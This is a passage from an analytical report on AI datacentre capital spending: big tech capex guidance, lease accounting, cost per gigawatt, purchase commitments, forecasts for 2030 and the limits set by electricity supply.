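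Microsoft, by contrast, cut its capex forecast by $5 billion in October. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that some capacity from other companies was arriving late (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft counts some leased datacentres as capex when the lease begins, so if a landlord finishes a building late, the spending moves to a later quarter. Hood also said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut doesn't suggest that Microsoft wants less compute.

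Alphabet's quarterly capital expenditure rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and then $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). To meet their 2026 guidance, Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, and Meta needs to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than it spent in the third.

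Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for 2026, on the other hand, looks too low. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September, so it spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment. About $39 billion of that was in the last quarter of 2025, which leaves roughly $171 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To meet its guidance, Amazon would have to spend only about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, a third less than in the third. That would be odd for a company that says it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, unless the third quarter included large early payments.

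### Oracle and the trend since 2023

Oracle is much smaller than the other four but spends heavily for its size, largely to build datacentres for OpenAI. Its capex was about $21 billion in the fiscal year to May 2025, and in December 2025 it forecast about $50 billion for the fiscal year to May 2026.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* tracks all five companies. Their combined capex has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it came close to $500 billion in 2025. That growth rate implies roughly $290 billion for 2024 and $170 billion for 2023, though these are estimates from the trend, not actual totals.

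Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued, which was more than companies and analysts expected at the time. The four largest have since raised their guidance to $720–740 billion. Adding $50 billion for Oracle gives $770–790 billion, which is closer to Epoch AI's projection than to the companies' January forecasts.

### Why the totals disagree

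Published totals for 2026 range from about $720 billion to over $1 trillion, partly because they cover different companies. TrendForce's total is $957 billion for nine US and Chinese companies. Subtracting the four largest companies' own spending guidance leaves $217–237 billion for the other five, including Oracle, if TrendForce measures the four companies' spending the same way they do. The research firm Dell'Oro expects datacentre capex to pass $1 trillion in 2026, according to Buckley's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*.

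Leases cause some of the other differences. Suppose a company moves into a $10 billion datacentre on a 20-year finance lease, a lease so long or so complete that accountants treat it much like a purchase. Epoch AI counts cash spending plus new finance leases, so its total would rise by $10 billion in the first year. Meta counts the principal it repays on such leases, which would average $0.5 billion a year. A company that reports only cash purchases would add nothing. None of these counts would include an ordinary operating lease.

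Counting finance leases makes little difference to Amazon's capex at the moment. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍奕龙, 2026) reports third-quarter capex of $75.9 billion, or $78.7 billion with finance leases. The difference matters more for companies that lease many of their buildings.

The companies' fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so a total for "2026 capex" can include spending from mid-2025. Microsoft's $170 billion is for the calendar year, so it is comparable with the others.

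Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. If the rest went on warehouses and other non-AI projects, about $28 billion of the four companies' $210 billion had little to do with AI datacentres.

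Dell'Oro tries to count only spending on datacentres. It puts the four largest US cloud providers at over $340 billion in 2025, and the top hyperscalers at over $420 billion. But it gives Amazon $125 billion, while D'Innocenzio puts the company's total capital spending that year at $128 billion. Amazon surely spent more than $3 billion on warehouses, delivery and satellites, so Dell'Oro's figure for Amazon probably includes some of that spending too.

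### What a gigawatt costs

The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from JLL, a property company that advises datacentre owners, puts the average cost of building a datacentre at $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up from $10.7 million in 2025 and $7.7 million in 2020. AI equipment can add up to another $25 million per megawatt, for a total of up to about $36 billion per gigawatt.

Electrical equipment typically takes 40–45% of construction costs and cooling another 15–20%, by a rough industry rule. Applying the middle of those ranges to JLL's figures gives this breakdown:

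| Part of a 1 GW AI datacentre | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Building and other construction | about 4.5 |
| Electrical equipment | about 5 |
| Cooling | about 2 |
| Chips, servers and networking | up to 25 |
| Total | up to about 36 |

Chips, servers and networking make up 69% of this total. Two other sources give similar shares. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, and 35% on datacentres. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is for computing hardware.

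The agreement is partly coincidence. Alphabet's split covers only one quarter's spending, and a company expanding this fast pays for buildings well before it fills them. Servers should therefore make up somewhat more than 65% of the cost of a finished site. Alphabet also buys ordinary servers, and its own TPUs probably cost it less than Nvidia's chips would.

The two parts also wear out at different speeds. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its datacentres to last between seven and 40. An owner who wants to keep a site up to date will have to replace the equipment, which is the larger part of the cost, long before the building.

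Estimates of the total vary more. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts the capital cost at only $25–30 billion per gigawatt, but this estimate dates from September 2025 and leaves out custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs. Patel's $50 billion, used earlier to estimate the cost of new capacity in 2030, is for newer Nvidia hardware. Memory prices have also risen sharply since S&P's estimate, so $36–50 billion per gigawatt looks more realistic for a site equipped today.

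Microsoft's spending is a rough check on these numbers. S&P says Microsoft and AWS each added at least a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft's capex that quarter was $37.5 billion, close to the total from JLL's figures. However, Microsoft had paid for much of the new capacity earlier, and was already paying for sites that would open later.

The midpoint of the four companies' guidance, $730 billion, would pay for about 15–20 GW of AI datacentres at $36–50 billion per gigawatt if it all went to them. But the companies will spend some of it on other things, and much of what they buy this year will start operating in 2027 or later.

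US government statistics show a much smaller amount, because they cover only the buildings. Construction spending on US datacentres reached an annual rate of $85 billion, up 73% in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). If all four companies split their money as Alphabet does, they would spend about $255 billion on datacentres this year, excluding servers. Some of their datacentres are abroad, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The government's count may also miss much of the electrical and cooling equipment.

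### Builders outside the big five

Many of the largest headline figures come from AI developers and their partners. The gigawatts they count may be announced, contracted or operating. A company can announce a plan without owing anyone money. A contract obliges someone to pay, usually if the supplier delivers on time, but construction may not have started.

The table gives figures from the dates shown, and several of these plans have changed since.

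| Builder | Announced | Contracted | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and partners (Stargate) | 10 GW for $500 billion, January 2025 | 4.5 GW with Oracle, July 2025 | first buildings in Abilene, Texas, since September 2025 |
| Anthropic | $50 billion for US sites with Fluidstack, November 2025 | up to 1 million Google TPUs, October 2025 | Amazon's Trainium site in Indiana, since October 2025 |
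| SpaceX's AI division | a gigawatt or more at Colossus 2 | none needed for its own buildings | Colossus, since 2024, and part of Colossus 2 |
| CoreWeave | over 5 GW by 2030, January 2026 | about 3.1 GW of power, end of 2025 | about 0.85 GW, end of 2025 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, May 2025 | 1 GW set aside for OpenAI | first 0.2 GW due in 2026 |

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had contracts for more than three times as much power as it was using. A growing company has to secure power years ahead, so the gap isn't a sign of failure. But counting all of that contracted power as AI capacity would have overstated CoreWeave's capacity by more than 2 GW.

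OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so adding their plans to the hyperscalers' spending would count the same datacentres twice and give a total that is much too large. If Oracle builds a site for OpenAI, the cost appears in Oracle's capex and again in the $500 billion announced for Stargate. S&P says Anthropic has committed to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips, but Amazon's capex already includes the chips it installs for Anthropic.

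The cloud companies report such contracts as backlog, which is revenue that customers have promised to pay for services they have not yet received. AWS's backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, according to 鲍奕龙. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These figures include services other than AI. The builders also buy cloud services from each other. Between its July and October results, Amazon signed new AWS agreements with Meta and Oracle as well as OpenAI.

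SpaceX is different because it owns its main AI sites and pays for them itself. Neither the four-company total nor Epoch AI's series includes that spending.

Chinese companies are building datacentres too, but few of their sites are among the world's largest. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon spent one and a half times that amount in a single quarter of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had found more than 60 very large AI datacentres operating or under construction by July 2026, and that only three of the top 60 were in China. These sites account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so China may have more capacity spread over smaller sites, or in places that outsiders have not identified.

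European public projects are smaller. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It has since enlarged the plan. A site of that size would draw roughly 0.2 GW, so five would match one of the American gigawatt sites. The Abu Dhabi campus would be much larger, at 5 GW, but most of that capacity is still only planned.

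### What the companies have promised to buy

Capex records what a company has already bought. The notes to its accounts list purchase commitments, which *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) defines as contracts to buy servers, power or buildings later. These commitments stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Buyers often get a place in the queue for scarce chips and memory by signing one.

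Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. It had another $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations, including $130.5 billion for data centre and energy leases, which brings the total to $1.08 trillion. At the end of June, its purchase commitments and other contractual obligations were $811 billion, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). If that figure is comparable with the $924.4 billion, Alphabet's commitments grew by over $110 billion in three months, more than twice what it spent on capex.

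Not all of these purchase commitments will become datacentre capex. Rijo lists chips, servers, electricity and video rights among Alphabet's commitments. Servers will count as capex when they arrive, but electricity and video rights will be running costs. Alphabet also sells complete TPU systems to other companies and holds the parts for them as inventory. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though Alphabet did not explain the increase.

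Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' datacentres and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. It owes nothing while the tenants keep paying, so this sum doesn't belong with the purchases.

On 30 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the breakdown as $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Meta had the second-largest total, at over $800 billion, slightly less than half of it for leases. A similar count in July reached about $2.4 trillion but excluded Oracle, so part of the increase comes from including Oracle.

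The five companies count their commitments differently. According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Meta's figure includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. Microsoft's figure for purchase and construction orders dates from the end of June, because the company had not updated it since. None of the five companies' figures include existing leases or debt.

A Wall Street Journal count in August also came to about $3 trillion, but it covered nine companies: the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026). Such a count can include the same chip more than once. If Alphabet orders accelerators from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders the dies and memory for them, both orders are purchase commitments. The Bloomberg count avoids most of this problem because its five companies mainly buy finished equipment.

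Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana shows how a datacentre can stay almost entirely out of a company's capex. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026). Meta is overseeing construction and will rent the site from 2029. The initial lease is for four years, with options to extend to 20, and Meta puts its initial commitment at about $12.3 billion.

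If Meta leaves early, it may have to compensate the bondholders. Meta considers this unlikely, so it has not recorded a liability. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of this project and of another in Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion. Outside investors are therefore responsible for about $33 billion of datacentre building that won't appear in Meta's capex.

Comparing the commitments with annual spending also overstates their size, because the contracts cover many years. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. Alphabet's commitments run past 2031. If its $924 billion of purchases were spread evenly over six years, they would come to about $154 billion a year, less than its capex in 2026. More of the spending probably falls in the early years, since companies don't order most of their AI chips six years ahead.

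## How much will be spent on datacentres by 2030?

Recent forecasts of datacentre spending in 2030 alone run from $1.1 trillion to $4 trillion, compared with roughly $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Some of the best-known figures are totals for several years, which makes the range look wider than it is. There are only forecasts to go on, because although the big American companies have signed purchase commitments that run past 2030, these don't show how much anyone will spend in a given year.

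### How McKinsey reached $6.7 trillion

The most quoted projection comes from the consultancy McKinsey. In April 2025, its paper *The cost of compute* estimated that the world's datacentres would need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, with $5.2 trillion for AI and $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing.

McKinsey started with demand for capacity. It expected all datacentres to need 219 GW in 2030, up from 82 GW in 2025, with AI growing from 44 GW to 156 GW. McKinsey's *Data center demands* projects that the AI capacity added each year will rise every year, from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. These additions total about 125 GW over six calendar years, though McKinsey sometimes calls the period five years.

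To turn gigawatts into dollars, McKinsey added up the cost of buildings, computing equipment and power supply. It also assumed that owners replace their AI accelerators every four years. The Japanese bank MUFG gives the breakdown for McKinsey's three scenarios:

| AI datacentres, 2025–2030 | Constrained | Middle | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added, GW | 78 | 125 | 205 |
| Buildings and their equipment, $ trillion | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
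| Chips, servers and networking, $ trillion | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Power supply, $ trillion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total, $ trillion | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Total per GW added, $ billion | 47 | 42 | 39 |

Buildings cost about $13 billion per added gigawatt in every scenario, and power costs $2–3 billion. Computing equipment costs $33 billion per added gigawatt in the constrained scenario but $23 billion in the accelerated one. Equipment spending in all three scenarios fits a formula of $1.3 trillion plus $16–17 billion per added gigawatt. The $1.3 trillion is presumably the cost of replacing accelerators that were already running, which owners have to pay however little they expand. If so, replacement makes up at least a quarter of the $5.2 trillion.

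McKinsey's equipment costs, at $16–17 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, now look low. Epoch AI's figure is $30 billion. If that figure were used and everything else stayed the same, McKinsey's middle scenario would cost about $7 trillion for AI alone.

The demand forecast is harder to check. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for about an eighteenth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey assumed that developers would use such savings to train more models and run more experiments, so total demand for compute would hardly change. Spending since then has been consistent with that assumption.

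In August 2026, McKinsey was still showing its April 2025 figures, while Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment worldwide would total about $1 trillion in 2026. Five years at that level would come to $5 trillion, almost the six-year total in McKinsey's middle scenario, so spending no longer has to grow after 2026 to reach that total.

### The main forecasts compared

PwC, another consultancy, commissioned Oxford Economics to model datacentre spending in 46 countries. PwC's *Data centre outlook* projects that spending will rise from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030. These figures are in 2025 dollars, according to The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says*, so inflation would make the actual amounts higher.

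The research firm Omdia expects datacentre spending to grow by 17% a year and reach $1.6 trillion in 2030, according to Briefly's *Omdia expects datacenter capex to hit $1.6T by 2030*. Omdia's *AI Factory Market Enters Industrialization Era as Five Dynamics Redefine AI Infrastructure* calls the $1.6 trillion "cumulative", but that must be a mistake, because the world will probably spend that much in 2026 and 2027 alone.

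Dell'Oro Group is much more bullish. Its *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* nearly doubled the firm's January forecast, citing higher spending plans at the hyperscalers, more power capacity and higher component costs.

Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* starts with a forecast of Nvidia's sales and assumes that Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on AI computing. It prices each chip at $80,500, including its share of the server, and assumes that it draws 3,000 watts. It adds $15 million per megawatt for the datacentre and $2.5 million per megawatt for new power supply. The result depends heavily on Nvidia's market share, because the same Nvidia sales would imply 25% more spending on computing if that share were 60%.

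The highest forecast is Nvidia's own. In November 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that AI infrastructure spending would reach $3–4 trillion a year by the end of the decade.

TrendForce, whose forecast ends in 2027, expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, up 60% from 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

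| Forecaster and date | Projection | Period | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | $6.7 trillion | 2025–2030, total | world; buildings, equipment and power | capacity demand, unit costs and replacement |
| JLL, 2026 | up to $3 trillion | 2026–2030, total | world; buildings and first equipment | new supply and cost per megawatt |
| PwC, September 2026 | $1.1 trillion | 2030 only | 46 countries; buildings and equipment | economic model |
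| TrendForce, October 2026 | over $1.5 trillion | 2027 only | nine companies' capex | company plans and component prices |
| Omdia, April 2026 | over $1.6 trillion | 2030 only | world | market growth of 17% a year |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2026 | $1.58 trillion | 2030 only | world, AI only; includes power | Nvidia's sales, scaled up |
| Dell'Oro Group, August 2026 | over $3 trillion | 2030 only | world | forecasts by customer and equipment type |
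| Nvidia, November 2025 | $3–4 trillion | one year, around 2030 | world, AI only | management's estimate |

Most of these forecasters benefit if people expect high spending. NVIDIA took in $107.6 billion from datacentre products in its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs earns fees from raising money for the companies involved, and JLL from leasing and selling the buildings. McKinsey and PwC advise investors, while Omdia, Dell'Oro and TrendForce sell market research to suppliers. These interests are a good reason to check the methods, but they don't mean the forecasts are too high. PwC has much the same interest as McKinsey, yet its figure for 2030 is the lowest.

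### Reconciling the totals

JLL expects a total of about $3 trillion of datacentre investment by 2030, as does the credit rating agency Moody's, according to Energy Central's *Moody's sees $3T in data center spending by 2030*. Dell'Oro expects the world to spend $3 trillion in 2030 alone. If spending grew at a steady rate from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030, the total for the five years would be $9.3 trillion.

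McKinsey and PwC forecast similar annual spending. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion total averages $1.1 trillion a year over six years. PwC's *Where to play in the increasingly diverse data centre economy* (2026) puts total spending through 2030 at about $5.1 trillion, or $1.0 trillion a year if the count starts in 2026.

News reports can also get the period wrong. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) gives Goldman's five-year total to 2030 as $7.6 trillion, but the bank's yearly figures add up to that only by 2031. Their total for 2026 to 2030 is about $6.0 trillion.

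Dividing each total by the capacity it pays for shows what else differs:

| Forecast | Capacity added, GW | Total, $ trillion | Per GW added, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, all datacentres | 100 | 2.2–3.2 | 22–32 |
| McKinsey, AI only | 125 | 5.2 | 42 |
| Goldman Sachs, AI only | 114 | 6.0 | 52 |

JLL's cost per gigawatt is the lowest because JLL counts only the first set of equipment and expects AI to be just half of all datacentre work in 2030. Ordinary servers cost much less per gigawatt than AI servers. Without equipment, JLL's figure would fall to $12 billion per gigawatt, so a forecast that covers only buildings can easily be a third of one that includes chips.

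Goldman's 114 GW is its $1.7 trillion of spending on datacentres divided by $15 million per megawatt. Its $4.0 trillion of spending on computing would buy about 148 GW of chips, more than the new buildings could hold. The extra chips presumably replace old ones in existing buildings. If Goldman counted only the chips for the new buildings, its cost would be $40–44 billion per gigawatt, well within the $36–50 billion range estimated earlier for a site equipped today.

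The forecasters don't even agree on how much capacity exists. These figures cover all datacentres, not just those for AI:

| Forecaster | 2025, GW | 2030, GW | Added, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 74 | 167 | 93 |
| McKinsey | 82 | 219 | 137 |
| JLL | 103 | 200 | 97 |
| TrendForce | 120 | no figure | no figure |

Longport reports Goldman's March 2026 forecast. TrendForce's 2025 figure is calculated from its estimate of a 29% rise to 155 GW in 2026, in a release reposted by ohsem.me (2026). The figures probably differ because of definitions, such as whether companies' own server rooms count and whether a gigawatt refers to the servers or the whole site. Calculating growth from one forecaster's starting point to another's end point would therefore be meaningless.

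### Can TrendForce and PwC both be right?

TrendForce expects nine companies to spend more in 2027 than PwC expects the whole world to spend in 2030. PwC's forecast of $1.1 trillion would be about $1.24 trillion in 2030 dollars, assuming 2.5% inflation. For both forecasts to be right, the nine companies would have to cut their spending by at least a sixth after 2027, even if nobody else built any datacentres.

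TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, while PwC expects the whole world to spend about $800 billion. If 13% of the $730 billion planned by the four largest companies goes on warehouses and other projects, as may have happened in the third quarter, about $635 billion is left for datacentres. PwC's figure would then leave only $165 billion for everyone else, which is less than TrendForce expects from the other five companies. PwC's starting point therefore looks too low.

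TrendForce's figure for 2027 may be somewhat high. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five big American hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion that year, and analysts on average expect $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). Chinese companies account for a little over a tenth of TrendForce's total. Allowing for the same Chinese share raises the two estimates to $1.2–1.35 trillion.

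Some of the increase is also unrelated to extra capacity. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60% because servers and components were getting more expensive and some suppliers wanted payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026). Prepaying in 2027 for chips that arrive in 2028 shifts spending from 2028 to 2027.

Memory is the largest part of this. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Applied to the October totals, these shares mean memory spending rises from about $450 billion to over $1 trillion, while spending on everything else falls from about $507 billion to $490 billion. That fall seems implausible, since Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the year to January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal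 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Even if the 68% is too high, spending will grow much faster than capacity. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory and HBM, measured in bits, to rise by only 27% in 2027.

PwC's forecast for 2030 could still turn out right if memory prices collapsed and the companies slowed their spending after 2027. TrendForce's forecast only requires memory to stay expensive for one more year, which is much more likely given the contracts buyers have already signed.

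### A simple projection

A short formula gives totals close to several of these forecasts:

spending = new GW × full cost per GW + replaced GW × equipment cost per GW

The table applies it to AI datacentres worldwide from 2026 to 2030. If AI did a quarter of all datacentre work in 2025, as JLL estimates, it had about 26 GW of capacity. McKinsey's figure was 44 GW. The table starts from 30 GW and assumes that owners installed 10 GW of that in 2025.

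| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025, GW | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Added each year, GW | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Full cost per GW, $ billion | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Equipment cost per GW, $ billion | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Equipment lifetime, years | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Equipment replaced by the end of 2030, GW | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Total for 2026–2030, $ trillion | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.5 |

In the middle case, owners add 125 GW for $5.5 trillion and replace the equipment in the original 30 GW for $0.9 trillion. If equipment lasts six years, only the 20 GW installed before 2025 needs replacing by 2030. If it lasts four years, everything installed in 2026 also needs replacing by then.

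Since AI investment is already about $1 trillion in 2026, the middle case requires an average of $1.35 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The high case requires an average of $2.9 trillion a year. If spending rose by the same amount each year to meet that average, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, the top of Nvidia's range. The low case requires an average of $0.55 trillion a year, which would mean cutting spending almost in half from its 2026 level. PwC gets a similar level for 2030 in a scenario where a severe trade war restricts the supply of advanced chips.

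Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives these totals:

| Assumption | Range | Total for 2026–2030, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added each year | 15–40 GW | 4.2–9.7 |
| Full cost per GW, with equipment in step | $36–50 billion | 5.3–7.3 |
| Equipment lifetime | 6–4 years | 6.1–7.2 |
| Starting capacity | 25–45 GW | 6.3–6.9 |

The capacity added each year has by far the largest effect on spending. Equipment lifetime matters little before 2030, because most of the equipment will still be new, but it matters much more afterwards. In the middle case, the world has 155 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2030. Replacing its equipment as it ages would eventually cost about $1.2 trillion a year if equipment lasts four years, or $0.8 trillion if it lasts six. PwC expects replacement to keep spending rising until 2050, when equipment makes up 93% of the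 total.

The cost per gigawatt also affects how much capacity the industry can add. With a fixed $6.4 trillion to spend, it can add 125 GW at $44 billion each, but only about 107 GW at $50 billion. A spending forecast that rises because memory costs more can therefore come with less new capacity.

This may already be happening in Dell'Oro's forecast. IEEE ComSoc reports that Dell'Oro expects growth in yearly capacity additions to peak in 2026 and then slow, but stay above 10% until 2030. If additions grew by 20% a year after 2026, they would double by 2030, but Dell'Oro expects spending to nearly triple. The difference would have to come from a higher cost per gigawatt or more spending on replacement.

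### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nearly all forecasts since 2023 have been too low. In December 2023 Lisa Su, the head of AMD, raised her six-month-old forecast for the 2027 AI accelerator market from $150 billion to $400 billion. Many people thought the new number was a sales pitch. By late 2026 Nvidia's datacentre revenue alone was running at $430 billion a year, though that includes networking.

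Wall Street analysts did no better. They began both 2024 and 2025 expecting the hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 20%. It grew by 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion and then $416 billion, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. In late 2025 the average forecast for 2026 was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs, but the four largest companies now plan to spend about $200 billion more.

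Forecasts of worldwide spending have also been too low. In August 2024, Dell'Oro Group's *Worldwide Data Center Capex to Grow at a 24 Percent CAGR* forecast growth of 24% a year until 2028, but spending rose by 57% in 2025. Its *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* (2025) was followed six months later by *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025), which raised the 2029 figure to $1.2 trillion. Dell'Oro now expects spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026, three years earlier than it first forecast. Its forecast for 2030 was $1.7 trillion in early 2026, as Fibre Systems reported, and over $3 trillion by August. In April 2025 Omdia expected spending of $1 trillion a year by 2030, according to TechRepublic. A year later it had raised that to more than $1.6 trillion, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Trillion-Dollar AIDC Boom Gets Real* (2026).

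TrendForce has revised its forecast for 2026 again and again:

| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026, $ billion | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over 520 | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | over 600 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over 710 | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | about 830 | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | 887 | 90% |
| October 2026 | 9 | 957 | 106% |

The first four rows come from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) and *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) gives the August figures. TrendForce added ByteDance to its list in May, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

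TrendForce underestimated capex growth partly because it didn't foresee how much memory prices would rise. It now expects contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270% during 2026. If cloud companies pay twice as much for memory on average in 2026 as in 2025, their capex will grow by about 58% at constant prices, rather than 106%. If they pay three times as much, it will grow by about 41%, almost exactly what TrendForce predicted in November 2025. TrendForce may therefore have been fairly accurate about how much equipment these companies would buy.

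Forecasts for later years have risen just as fast. In September Goldman Sachs expected six companies to spend $1.73 trillion in 2026–27 and $4.14 trillion in 2028–30, according to 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* (2026). The total, $5.9 trillion, is nearly as much as the bank forecast in March for AI datacentres worldwide. Nvidia's latest outlook implies revenue of very roughly $630–840 billion in the year to January 2028, compared with the $661 billion that Goldman forecast in March for all AI computing in 2027.

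Past forecasts were too low, but that alone doesn't justify raising every forecast for 2030. The misses all come from the same boom, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. Forecasts based on company plans will tend to be too low while the plans are growing and too high once companies begin to cut. The hyperscalers' capex fell slightly in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion. Dell'Oro has doubled its forecast, which suggests that some forecasters have already adjusted for their earlier caution.

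The average analyst forecast still looks cautious. Vanguard's figures for it show hyperscaler capex jumping to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030. This seems to reflect analysts' reluctance to guess so far ahead more than a prediction of a plateau. At the other extreme, Dell'Oro's $3 trillion would pay for 50–60 GW of new AI capacity in 2030 after replacements, at least twice the middle case's yearly additions. ASML's machines could probably support that, but the money and electricity would be much harder to find.

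Worldwide spending on datacentres seems most likely to be $1.5–2 trillion in 2030, though it could easily be much higher or lower. Reaching that range would take little growth after 2027. But a fall in spending wouldn't necessarily mean that companies were building less. If memory makes up half of their spending and its price halves, the same number of datacentres would cost a quarter less.

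## Could power, construction or finance stop the projected buildout?

Power shortages and construction problems are already delaying datacentres, but they have changed the largest companies' spending by only a few percent. Finance is a bigger threat to the 2030 forecasts, because the four largest spenders have nearly used up the spare cash from their businesses and AI revenue is still well short of what the new datacentres will need to earn.

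### How much electricity datacentres use

In its November outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects datacentres to use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA's earlier *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecast a rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

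Both forecasts imply growth of about 15% a year, slightly below 2025's 17%, even though the largest companies now spend 84% more than a year ago. The agency also seems to expect less investment than most forecasters. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports the agency's figures as $565 billion in 2025 and about $4 trillion in total by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, less than the world is spending now.

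In the middle case worked out earlier, which adds 25 GW of AI capacity a year, about 112 GW of new capacity would be running by the middle of 2030. At 70% of full power, it would use about 690 TWh a year, more than the 465–515 TWh that the IEA expects all datacentres together to add. If the IEA is right, either companies will build less than the middle case assumes, or their sites will run at about half of their capacity on average. Both are possible, since owners fill their sites gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

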